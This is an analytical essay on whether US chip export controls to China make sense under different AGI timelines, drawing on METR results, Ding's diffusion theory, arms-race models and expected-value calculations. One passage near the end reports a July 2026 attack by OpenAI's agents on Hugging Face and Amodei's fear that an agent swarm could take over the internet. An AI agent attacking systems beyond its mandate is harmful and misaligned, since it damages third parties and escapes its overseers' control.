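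METR then updated its measurements of public models on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about ten weeks within a year.

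Models did much worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This matters for forecasts of AGI because choosing what to research next also requires judgement, and it can take years to find out whether the choice was right.

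The best evidence for the sceptics comes from inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI's and Google's records of how their staff use AI show it handling much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of the longest real research tasks OpenAI's models complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027. But Naam still calls the models' abilities impressive, and slower growth than forecast gives little reason to think AI has hit a wall.

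### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

Current forecasts are far apart, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | AI fully takes over its own improvement | Possibly 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, strictly defined | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |
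| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, strictly defined | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

An automated coder is AI that can do all the programming at an AI company. AI Futures Project published the two medians in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, used a much harder test in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An automated coder could therefore arrive in 2030 and AGI of that kind in 2050.

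The 2050 median is also conditional. The experts first estimated the chance that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and their median answer was 80 percent. They then gave a year, assuming this would happen. Half of 80 percent is 40, so their answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and an even chance somewhat later.

These experts' answers are the best support for the Brookings premise, although they gave them in April and May, before METR's November findings. But the essay's argument also depends on the years before AGI being uneventful. If AI does all the programming at American developers by 2030, a lead in computing power could matter a great deal 20 years before any system passes the Institute's test.

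### Forty years from the dynamo to the factory

Jeffrey Ding's argument doesn't require AI progress to slow down. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity. Such a technology keeps improving and has uses almost everywhere, but people get the full benefit only after changing a lot around it. Factory owners, for example, gained most from electricity after giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the building. American electrification did not take off until the 1920s, four decades after major advances such as the light bulb.

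Armed forces were no quicker. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took another 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. The US Army struggled to keep electricians, whom it paid about $40 a month when private companies paid about $100.

Ding and Dafoe compared Britain and Russia before and during the First World War to find out what held armies back. Russia had little electrical industry and failed to electrify its army. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans had access to detailed Russian marching orders, partly because the Russians lacked the skills to encrypt their messages. The Germans captured 100,000 men. Yet Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which required only a small group of specialists. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours countries with a broad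 base of engineers and industry, even if others copy the inventions.

They date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s, so if AI follows electricity's timeline, it would not transform armies until about the 2050s. They admit that one historical case is limited evidence and that AI differs from electricity, for instance because some AI systems can act on their own.

Ding's main point for chip policy is that the benefits of denying China chips arrive before the harms. Denial may give America a lead of a year or two in AI models. Meanwhile, China builds its own chip industry, and companies reorganise their supply chains so that future controls cannot reach them. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the lead may have disappeared by then, while the harms remain.

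Suppose America gets a powerful model in 2028 and takes 15 years to put it to use in half its economy, while China gets an equal model in 2029 and takes ten. America would reach the halfway point in 2043 and China in 2039, so China's faster adoption would far outweigh America's one-year head start. A Chinese engineer replying to Amodei's DeepSeek essay took a similarly long view in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, writing that export controls may change the pace of competition but will not stop the spread of advanced AI. Amodei would largely agree, but he thinks a delay of a year or two could be decisive.

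Ding's theory does not directly support selling China more chips, because hospitals and factories also need chips to run AI models. A shortage would slow China's adoption of AI as well as its research. A longer AGI timeline therefore favours looser controls only if Chinese chipmakers can make up the shortage within the decade or so that adoption takes, which is plausible but far from certain.

### "In weeks, not years"

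In May 2026 Ding applied this theory to Anthropic's *2028* paper. He complained in ChinAI that he had been hearing since 2017 that AGI was two years away, and the dates in Anthropic's own forecasts have slipped, which gives him some support. His more important objection was to the assumption that a new capability changes the balance of power almost immediately.

Anthropic wrote that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, a government can field it "in weeks, not years". Ding traced the claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He replied that there was plenty of evidence of hype about AI drones, and that armies still had many problems to solve before they could use them on a large scale.

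A unit that already flies drones can probably install better software within weeks. But to cause the shift in the balance of power that Anthropic fears, an army would also have to change its training, supply and command, and the Ukrainian example is weak evidence of how long that takes.

Ding's modern example is an OpenAI team of three engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They also had to redefine their jobs as mainly designing the conditions in which AI agents worked and monitoring the results. The team did make these changes, but Ding expects the same adjustment to take much longer across a whole economy or army, which seems reasonable.

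He also disputes that China would put similar models to better use. By his figures, Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and China's army lags well behind America's in sharing technology and staff with civilian industry. He argues in The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. If he is right, a narrow American lead in models is less dangerous than Anthropic thinks.

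### What would count against Ding

Ding's argument is about the time between a capability and its effect on a country, so better benchmark scores don't refute it. If that lag is 20 years, AGI arriving in 2028 instead of 2035 would move the effect from 2055 to 2048. The METR results that undermine the Brookings premise therefore do little to weaken Ding's.

One detail of METR's work at Anthropic fits his theory. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but the company's progress had only about doubled. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and noted that faster individuals do not speed up the whole company as much.

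Evidence about adoption would be a much better test of Ding's theory. Any of the following would count heavily against it:

- Productivity rises sharply across a whole economy, including outside software, within a few years of a major advance in models.
- An army reorganises its logistics, intelligence and command around AI in a few years and fights noticeably better as a result.
- A country with excellent models but weak industry overtakes one with a much broader industrial base.

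So far there is one small piece of evidence of this kind. If METR is right, AI roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic within about a year, much faster than electricity changed factories. But Anthropic is an unusually easy place to adopt AI, since its staff build the models and much of their work is programming.

### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

Anthropic argues that advanced models will speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and will help build their own successors. A reader commenting on Ding's essay similarly objected that he gave only a sentence to the possibility of AI improving itself. Ding acknowledged that self-improvement could make AI spread faster than earlier technologies, but answered with the OpenAI example.

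There are good reasons to expect AI to be adopted faster than electricity was. Electricity needed wires, motors and rebuilt factories, while a customer can use a new model over the internet on the day of its release. AI also gets cheaper quickly. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. AI might also do some of the redesigning and retraining that took people decades with electricity.

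The strongest figures for this come from companies that sell AI, and they mostly concern software. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic says its typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. More code does not necessarily mean more useful products, and METR found models weakest at judgement, which people need a lot of to reorganise a hospital or a navy. AI may well transform software research within a few years but take much longer to change shipyards.

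### Cyberattacks need few people

A government needs a capable model, some chips and a small team of specialists to break into a foreign power grid, but it doesn't have to reorganise its economy. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. It quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared the American model to an automatic Gatling gun and China's efforts to sharpening swords.

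Ding concedes that this claim has "some validity", because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige developers to share such abilities with the state. But he adds that the rules don't make clear which companies they cover or how serious a flaw must be before it has to be reported. He also doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and notes that Mozilla's work with Mythos showed that many of its systems were already fairly well protected.

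Cyberattacks are still the best exception to his theory. Judging by his own historical account, they resemble submarines more than electrification, since a small group of experts can use them well even if the rest of the country lags behind. A lead of a few months is valuable here because defenders can use the better model to repair their systems before an attacker has anything similar, though much depends on whether they make the repairs in time.

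### Controls that need no date

China's armed forces can use AI now, so the official military case for chip controls doesn't depend on AGI. In its comparison of the two countries' strategies, Brookings says China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defence and attack. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. It also cites facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang as evidence that repression does not require AGI.

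This case is a persuasive reason to keep chips from the Chinese military, but it may not justify a ban on the whole country. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, called the H200 sales a fair trade-off as long as they did not let Chinese military or intelligence agencies do things they otherwise could not. It wanted to know for certain how the government would prevent that.

Broad controls are hard to justify by present military use. An army can run a finished model for a few units on a small number of servers, which smugglers could supply even under a strict ban. CSIS argues that the controls are about advanced AI, for which developers may need millions of chips by 2030. Denying China millions of chips makes most sense as a way to hold back its best models, so the broader the ban, the more its supporters need to justify it with forecasts of what those models will be able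 to do and when.

Supporters of a wide ban can reply that the military will get whatever Chinese companies have, which would make checks on individual buyers useless. The Pentagon says that several of the companies BIS approved for H200s have military ties. But Ding found that the Chinese army is poor at drawing on civilian industry. If he is right, Washington could rely more on screening buyers and less on limiting China's total computing power, although it would still need reliable information about who uses the chips after they arrive.

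## Objections to chip denial that accept short timelines

A person can expect AGI by 2028 and still doubt that keeping chips from China will help. A new ban may come too late to affect Chinese models by then. Apart from timing, some critics think China could steal the finished model, or might attack if it expected to lose the race. They also question whether a bigger American lead would make anyone more careful, and suggest that Washington might get more by trading chips for an agreement on AI. Some of these objections are reasons to drop the ban, while others are only reasons not to rely on it alone.

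### What could China do with a stolen model?

A country that steals a finished model's weights gets the model without needing the chips that trained it. For this reason, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* doubts the unipolar world Amodei describes. It predicts that if models smarter than almost all humans appear in 2026 or 2027, China and several other countries will be able to steal the first ones almost immediately.

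The best reply, from the same post, is that the thieves probably wouldn't have enough chips to compete. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a paper for the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at 16 to one, the same ratio as IFP's.

Suppose China steals a model that can do an AI researcher's work, and has enough chips to run a million copies. With nine times the compute, America could run nine million. If both countries used their copies to develop better AI, America would pull ahead again, but its research would not be nine times as fast as China's, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack guesses that an American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one would do research about 1.9 times as fast.

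A shortage of chips would therefore limit what China could do with a stolen model across its economy or in research. It would protect much less against cyberattacks, which require far fewer copies of the model.

Outsiders know little about how well AI companies guard their weights. Parrack, citing a 2024 report by the think tank RAND, writes that frontier developers are not on track to secure themselves against a foreign government and would probably need help. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* describes the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account while building AI companies in China. He took infrastructure designs rather than weights, so the case shows only that an insider could get valuable secrets out of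 a large company. A theft of weights might never become public, and the victim might not notice it.

Model theft is a reason not to rely on chip denial alone, but it doesn't justify abandoning denial, because if China can steal American models, chips are the main advantage America has left. Theft does make it less likely that chip controls could keep those models from China for years. Anthropic has long asked for both chip controls and limits on access to model weights. Its co-founder Jack Clark urged Congress to strengthen controls on computing power and to restrict exports of certain model weights (Clark, 2025).

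### Could a successful ban provoke an attack?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if America obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest one answer. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. All three take seriously the possibility of superintelligence, which they define as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". They reason as follows:

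1. A state sees a rival getting close to superintelligence.
2. If the rival loses control of it, every country is in danger.
3. If the rival keeps control, it could dominate every other country.
4. The state therefore has a reason to stop the project either way, by secretly spoiling a training run, for example, or by bombing a data centre.

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. As precedents, it notes that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so the precedents show that people consider such attacks, but not that governments usually carry them out.

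Short timelines make this objection stronger. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, America is one to two years ahead in 2028 and extending its lead. A Chinese leader who expected this would have a reason to act before 2028, whereas one who expected AGI in 2040 could wait for China's own chip industry to catch up. The danger depends on whether Beijing believes that AGI is near. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI, but American rhetoric might change their minds. Stan quotes Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen, who said that once people describe AI as settling national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Such infrastructure is an obvious target, though Liu was not making a threat.

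Taiwan is another possible target, because its factories make most of Nvidia's chips. Under a ban, China would lose less by disrupting them, since it already cannot buy their best AI chips, although it would still lose many ordinary ones. But attacking Taiwan would be a very slow way to catch up. If China has compute equal to 4.6 million H100s, as IFP estimates, and America has nine times as much, the gap is about 37 million H100s, and Huawei would need about 40 years to make the equivalent at its 2026 rate. An attack could still stop American compute from growing, which would delay AGI if AGI needs more chips than America already has. Hendrycks and colleagues want America to make high-end chips at home partly to avoid this risk.

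Beijing also has milder ways to retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that China could further restrict the rare earths used in precision-guided missiles and drones. In the same article, Chan points out that American data centres also depend on many Chinese components, so China could slow their construction without an attack.

The risk of provoking China is an objection to chip denial itself, because China's motive to attack grows as the ban becomes more effective. But the objection applies equally to a large American lead gained in any other way, such as through better algorithms. It is also stronger against a permanent lead than against a delay of a year or two that America uses to make AI safer. Tone may also matter. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks that an "aggressively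 adversarial framing" makes good outcomes less likely.

### Does a larger lead make anyone more careful?

Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were evenly matched in AI, it would make sense for both to keep advancing regardless of the danger. He thinks a lead would let America slow down. Jeffrey Ding replied in ChinAI that he was "not convinced that a large U.S. lead in AI necessarily produces safer outcomes", and cited the mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

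In this model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain ability and decides how many precautions to take. Taking more precautions slows a team down but lowers the chance of disaster if that team wins.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and each would hate losing to the other as much as a disaster. Full precautions slow a team by one unit, and the leader is 0.3 units faster than its rival. If the leader takes more than 30 percent of full precautions, the rival can skip its own and win. So the leader stops at 30 percent, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.6 units, the leader can take 60 percent of full precautions, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. If each team hated losing only half as much as a disaster, the leader could take 60 percent of full precautions with a lead of only 0.3 units, because the rival would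 rather lose to a careful leader than win recklessly.

This case supports Anthropic. The passage Ding quotes covers a different case, in which each team knows only its own ability. There, adding teams increases the danger if skill matters little compared with cutting corners, but can reduce it if skill matters a lot. That result is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead, so it supports Ding less than he suggests.

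Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reached a more mixed result. In its model, states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. Overall, risk is lower when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. These results also favour a wide, visible gap. But the paper finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner, and the case for denial assumes that a lead of a year or two could decide the race.

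The bigger problem for Anthropic's claim is that American companies also race one another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the Armstrong model, in which the winner's precautions depend on the gap between the first team and the second. The closest rival of a leading American company is usually another American company, and chip controls on China do not widen the gap between them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. American companies may fear one another less than they fear China, which would help. But without common rules, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might use up a two-year lead over China by racing one another.

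A larger US lead could also make China less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. An experimental game is weak evidence about how governments behave, but the result matters because a reckless Chinese project could cause a disaster even without winning the race.

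American politics in 2026 gives some support to both sides. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed slowing AI on the grounds that America must not lose its lead over China. According to 80,000 Hours, Sacks had argued that a lead of only six to nine months meant "every month counts". A two-year lead would make that argument harder to defend, but a president who thinks "whoever wins AI wins" might want to race anyway.

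This objection counts mainly against denying chips without also restraining American developers. A lead gives those developers time, but they will probably use it to race one another unless a law or an agreement stops them. Only the possible effect on Chinese caution would still count against denial if such restraints were in place.

### Does Amodei's slowdown depend on chip controls?

Amodei proposed three steps in his September 2026 essay on pacing AI development. They depend on chip controls to different degrees:

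- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company and check its safety practices. This doesn't depend on chip controls, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for a change in export policy.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Kumari notes that Amodei thinks the American lead limits how far they can slow down. He wants that lead to be "as large as possible", in words NDTV quotes, and sees chip controls as one way to protect it.
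- Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. This doesn't require chip controls, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants Washington to pursue it while "holding the line on export controls".

His plan therefore depends on an American lead, and chip controls are one of several ways to preserve it. He also wants measures against distillation and, as The Indian Express reports, stronger protection against model theft.

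The American lead looks too short to provide the extra year or two he hopes to gain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow American developers so closely, by copying their models and using methods they have already proved. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. The gap might hardly change if American companies held each new model back for six more months.

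American companies also have a lead in compute. A laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival could match the rival's research with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack takes this as evidence that America has room to slow down. Selling China more chips would shrink that lead. If China had received all 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell, a nine-to-one American advantage would have fallen to about four or five to one. Someone who wants American companies to slow down before China agrees to do the same therefore has a good reason to support chip controls, even if they reject the rest of Anthropic's argument.

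### Trading chips for an agreement

Washington could also offer to relax its controls if China accepted limits on dangerous AI. The two governments have started talking. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Axios reported that the two countries had also agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue. Two months later, Washington tightened its rules on rented computing power. The governments could evidently agree to talk while most of the chip controls stayed in place, but a reporting channel requires much less of them than a limit on training would.

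Amodei has long doubted that much more cooperation with China is possible. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that agreements with China might make things 10 percent safer, and that more serious cooperation would take compelling evidence that AI threatened every country. He now thinks the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face was a serious warning, and he believes a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. But he is still unwilling to trade away the export controls.

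Chinese critics think this position contradicts itself. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained to the state newspaper Global Times that Amodei admits a slowdown will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Ding objects more specifically that he thinks tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if on-chip verification becomes useful. This would mean building chips whose use can be verified, so that each country could check whether the other was keeping to an agreed limit on training. It would be harder to get such a system into Chinese data centres if China ran its AI entirely on Huawei's chips. Ding accepts that the controls may still be justified despite this drawback.

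A trade would face other problems. Beijing has kept out many of the chips that Washington was willing to sell, so it may not give up much for them. Washington would also lose much of its leverage once the chips had shipped. It could rent out computing capacity instead, but China would keep any model it had already trained. An agreement to pause would be even harder to reach because it would preserve the gap between the two countries. A larger gap would give Beijing less reason to accept a pause, and Washington would give up more by letting China catch up first.

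Chatham House criticises both Biden and Trump for treating chips as a prize to withhold or trade. It proposes adding limits on training compute, restrictions on who can query advanced models and at what scale, and identity checks for cloud customers. Evading all of these would be much harder than smuggling chips. Chatham House still expects export controls to remain a key tool, so its objection is to relying on chip denial alone.

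The case for a trade is an argument against permanent denial, but Washington can offer to lift only restrictions it has imposed. It would also have to avoid trading the concession for something else. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told NDTV that leaders on both sides have to weigh AI against every other issue between them, including rare earths and the war in Iran. Washington's offer will also lose value as Huawei's output grows.

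## Choosing a chip policy without knowing the date

Washington has to choose a chip policy before anyone knows when AGI will arrive, and current forecasts run from 2027 to 2050 or later. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser when the controls began, said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in summer 2025 that he considered transformative AI within a couple of years "a distinct possibility". He thought that was enough reason to plan for it, but he did not think it was certain even by 2030. Segal also warns against relying on one forecast in *The AI Balance of Power*, writing that superintelligence could be three to five years away if larger models keep improving as many AI companies expect, but that it "is not a given".

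### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Foreign Affairs, ask three questions about the future of AI:

1. Will progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or level off for a long time? By superintelligence they mean AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" AI, which might be superb at mathematics and still struggle with judgement.
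2. Is it hard or easy to catch up with a breakthrough? It is easy if rivals can steal a model, distil it or reproduce it on older chips.
3. Is China racing to build the best models, or does it mainly want to use AI widely and copy American advances later?

The three questions have two possible answers each, which makes eight possible worlds. The article discusses export controls only in the four where China is racing, so the other four entries in the last column are inferences from its broader advice.

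| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What it implies for chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten them as far as officials can enforce them |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Keep them to protect the lead, with less urgency (inferred) |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | They buy time at best, and are useless if China has good chips of its own |
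| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | They might prolong a brief lead (inferred) |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Keep them, but do not let them hinder American sales elsewhere |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Moderate controls are enough (inferred) |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | They help less, and might even hinder the spread of American AI |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | The case for them is weakest (inferred) |

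The usefulness of chip controls depends on China's position as well as on the prospects for superintelligence. In World 3, superintelligence is achievable, but Sullivan and Feldman think the controls become "essentially useless" if China has a workable supply of its own chips. They still consider the controls valuable in World 5, where nobody builds superintelligence, because China is racing and cannot easily reproduce American advances. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 could therefore have less reason to support the controls than someone who thinks it will never be built.

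The evidence on whether China is catching up is mixed. Chinese models trail American ones by only months, but Huawei produces only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia. This is consistent with the article's claim that models may be much easier to copy than the hardware, infrastructure and skills behind them. If superintelligence is achievable and China is racing, this would be the version of World 3 in which the controls still gain some time.

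China may not be racing to build AGI, as Chan told Congress, but the article predicts that it would probably start "overnight" if America reached superintelligence. A new chip ban takes a year or more to affect Chinese models, so Washington could not wait until then to impose one. This is a reason to keep some controls even if China currently shows little interest in AGI.

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds, such as World 1. This method favours controls unless officials examine the drawbacks of controls in the other seven worlds just as carefully. They say little about those drawbacks, and Sullivan's reputation is at stake because he helped run the administration that introduced the controls.

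### Control, diffusion and leverage

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Sam Winter-Levy drew on dozens of interviews to describe three strategies for AI exports:

- Control: only a small group of close allies gets the best chips and models.
- Diffusion: American companies sell quickly and widely, before competitors establish themselves.
- Leverage: Washington trades access for concessions, such as better security or a promise to avoid Huawei.

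The paper is mainly about exports to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but its observation about timelines also applies to China. Control appeals to people who expect sudden breakthroughs soon, because even a brief delay to rivals may then be worth trying, while diffusion appeals more to those who expect AI to spread through economies over decades, as electricity did.

That is only a tendency, and Sullivan does not fully fit it. He takes near-term AGI seriously and wants to deny China the best chips, but he also told the podcast that he wanted the world to run on American chips. He supported sales to the Gulf if buyers met high security standards.

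Timing also affects leverage, which is most useful if AGI is far enough away for negotiations to finish but arrives before Huawei can supply the same customers. Negotiations are slow. Microsoft complained about how long it waited for licences to supply its partnership with G42, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment. American bargaining power will also shrink as Chinese chip production grows.

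### A small expected-value model

A simple calculation can show how a forecast combines with other beliefs. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives while the controls are holding China back, which means after a ban has begun to affect Chinese models and before China can make enough chips itself. Denial brings a benefit *B* if that happens, and a cost *C* if it doesn't, from lost sales and a stronger Huawei. Then:

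Expected value of denial = *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose *p* is 0.35 and *B* is 9. If *C* is 1, denial is worth 3.15 − 0.65 = +2.5, and its value is positive whenever *p* exceeds 0.10. If *C* is 6, denial is worth 3.15 − 3.9 = −0.75, and *p* would have to exceed 0.40 for its value to be positive. Two people with the same forecast can therefore disagree about a ban because one expects it to do more harm.

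A high *p* also differs from a short timeline. The table compares two imaginary forecasters under the assumptions that the existing controls already affect Chinese models, that a new ban would start to affect them in 2029, and that China could replace the missing chips after 2035.

| | AGI in 2027–2028 | AGI in 2029–2035 | AGI later or never | *p* for a new ban | *p* for existing controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
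| Forecaster A | 60% | 25% | 15% | 25% | 85% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 55% |

If *B* is 9 and *C* is 6 for both policies, denial is worthwhile only if *p* is above 40 percent. Forecaster A would keep the existing controls but reject a new ban, because A thinks AGI will probably arrive before the ban works. Forecaster B, who has the longer timeline, would support both.

### Where the camps put different numbers

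The two camps disagree about all three inputs. Amodei gives a high probability of AGI within a few years, while Sacks and the Brookings essay give a low one. Amodei also puts *B* very high, because he thinks a lead might become permanent. Ding puts it much lower, because he expects the balance of power to change over decades.

Huang thinks *C* is high because Nvidia's lost sales would help Huawei grow. Amodei thinks it is close to zero in China because Beijing will build its own chip industry anyway. If *C* is zero, denial is worthwhile at any probability above zero, which fits Amodei's opposition to sales even on a long timeline. So the dispute over Chinese industrial policy matters as much as the dispute over AGI, and outsiders can check its claims more easily. Beijing's limits on imports and Huawei's shortage of memory suggest that *C* is lower than Huang claims.

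It is not even clear what *B* should include. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sullivan for the podcast, said the aim of the controls' defenders seemed to have shifted from denying China advanced military uses, to denying it frontier models, to just stopping it from running as many AI agents as America. Sullivan replied that the aim was still a national security advantage. Having more AI agents than China would be useful whether or not AGI arrived, so someone who adopts that aim has less reason to care about the date.

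The calculation leaves out several other things:

- Nvidia loses sales even if AGI arrives while the controls are working. If *B* does not already allow for that loss, the formula becomes *p* × *B* − *C*. With *C* at 6, the result falls from −0.75 to −2.85, and denial needs a probability above two-thirds.
- *B* could be negative if a successful ban led China to attack or to take more risks with AI.
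- Denial could itself reduce *p*, if it helped China build its own chip industry sooner.
- Beijing may keep American chips out anyway. Washington's decision then makes little difference, so both *B* and *C* shrink.

### Which mistakes can Washington undo?

The calculation also treats the decision as permanent. The US government can change its policy, but neither selling nor denying chips is easy to undo.

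If Washington allows chip sales to China and later regrets it, it can block further shipments but can't recover chips already delivered. Those chips do matter less as China's total compute grows. The 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 equal about 19 percent of IFP's estimate of China's current compute, but only 10 percent of its estimate for 2027. That decline does little to reassure someone who expects AGI in 2028, and Chinese developers will still have any models they have trained on the chips by then.

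If Washington blocks chip sales to China and regrets it, it can reverse the decision the next day, but the customers may have gone. In August, James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the reopened sales had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had cornered the market. Beijing had pushed companies towards those chips, so the ban was not the only cause. People who favour diffusion also cite commercial satellites, where American export controls may have helped foreign competitors grow, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper.

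Suppose that Washington would know within a year whether AGI was going to arrive while the controls were working. That is optimistic, but some evidence would certainly come in. Take the case with *B* at 9 and *C* at 6, in which a permanent ban loses 0.75:

- Washington bans sales now and lifts the ban if AGI turns out not to be near. If a year of denial costs 1, this is worth 0.35 × 9 − 0.65 × 1 = +2.5.
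- Washington sells now and imposes a ban if AGI turns out to be near. If the late start halves the benefit, this is worth 0.35 × 4.5, or about +1.6.

A temporary ban can thus be the better choice even if a permanent one would be a mistake. But if Chinese customers leave at once and never return, most of the loss comes in the first year. If that year's loss is 4, the temporary ban is worth only about +0.6, and selling first is better. On these numbers, the two choices are equally good when that year's loss is about 2.4.

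The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), an American research centre, calls the timeline debate "fundamental" and recommends controls that officials can adapt as the technology changes. But changing controls too often causes problems. Chatham House says Washington's reversals have produced "the worst of both worlds", because suppliers cannot plan. A Chinese customer who expects another ban also has good reason to buy from Huawei even while American chips are available.

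Washington could limit this damage by announcing in advance what would make it tighten or loosen the controls. Sullivan and Feldman suggest tracking how fast AI progresses, how quickly rivals copy new abilities and how much China invests. By contrast, the SAFE Chips Act's 30-month freeze would give companies certainty but leave officials unable to respond to new evidence.

### Between a total ban and free sales

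Washington can also choose something between selling China every chip and selling it none. Each of the main compromises makes sense under different beliefs.

| Policy | Best for someone who believes | What Washington can undo later |
|---|---|---|
| Volume cap | The first shipments keep most of the customers, and the later ones do most of the damage | Future shipments |
| Older chips only | The contest will last several chip generations, and China cannot make up for quality with quantity | Future shipments |
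| Rental with monitoring | The date of AGI is very uncertain, and inspectors can tell what customers are doing | Access to the chips, but not models already trained |
| Sales to allies, denial to China | Compute limits China's AI, and American technology keeps customers who have a choice | Future shipments, and some uses of chips already installed |

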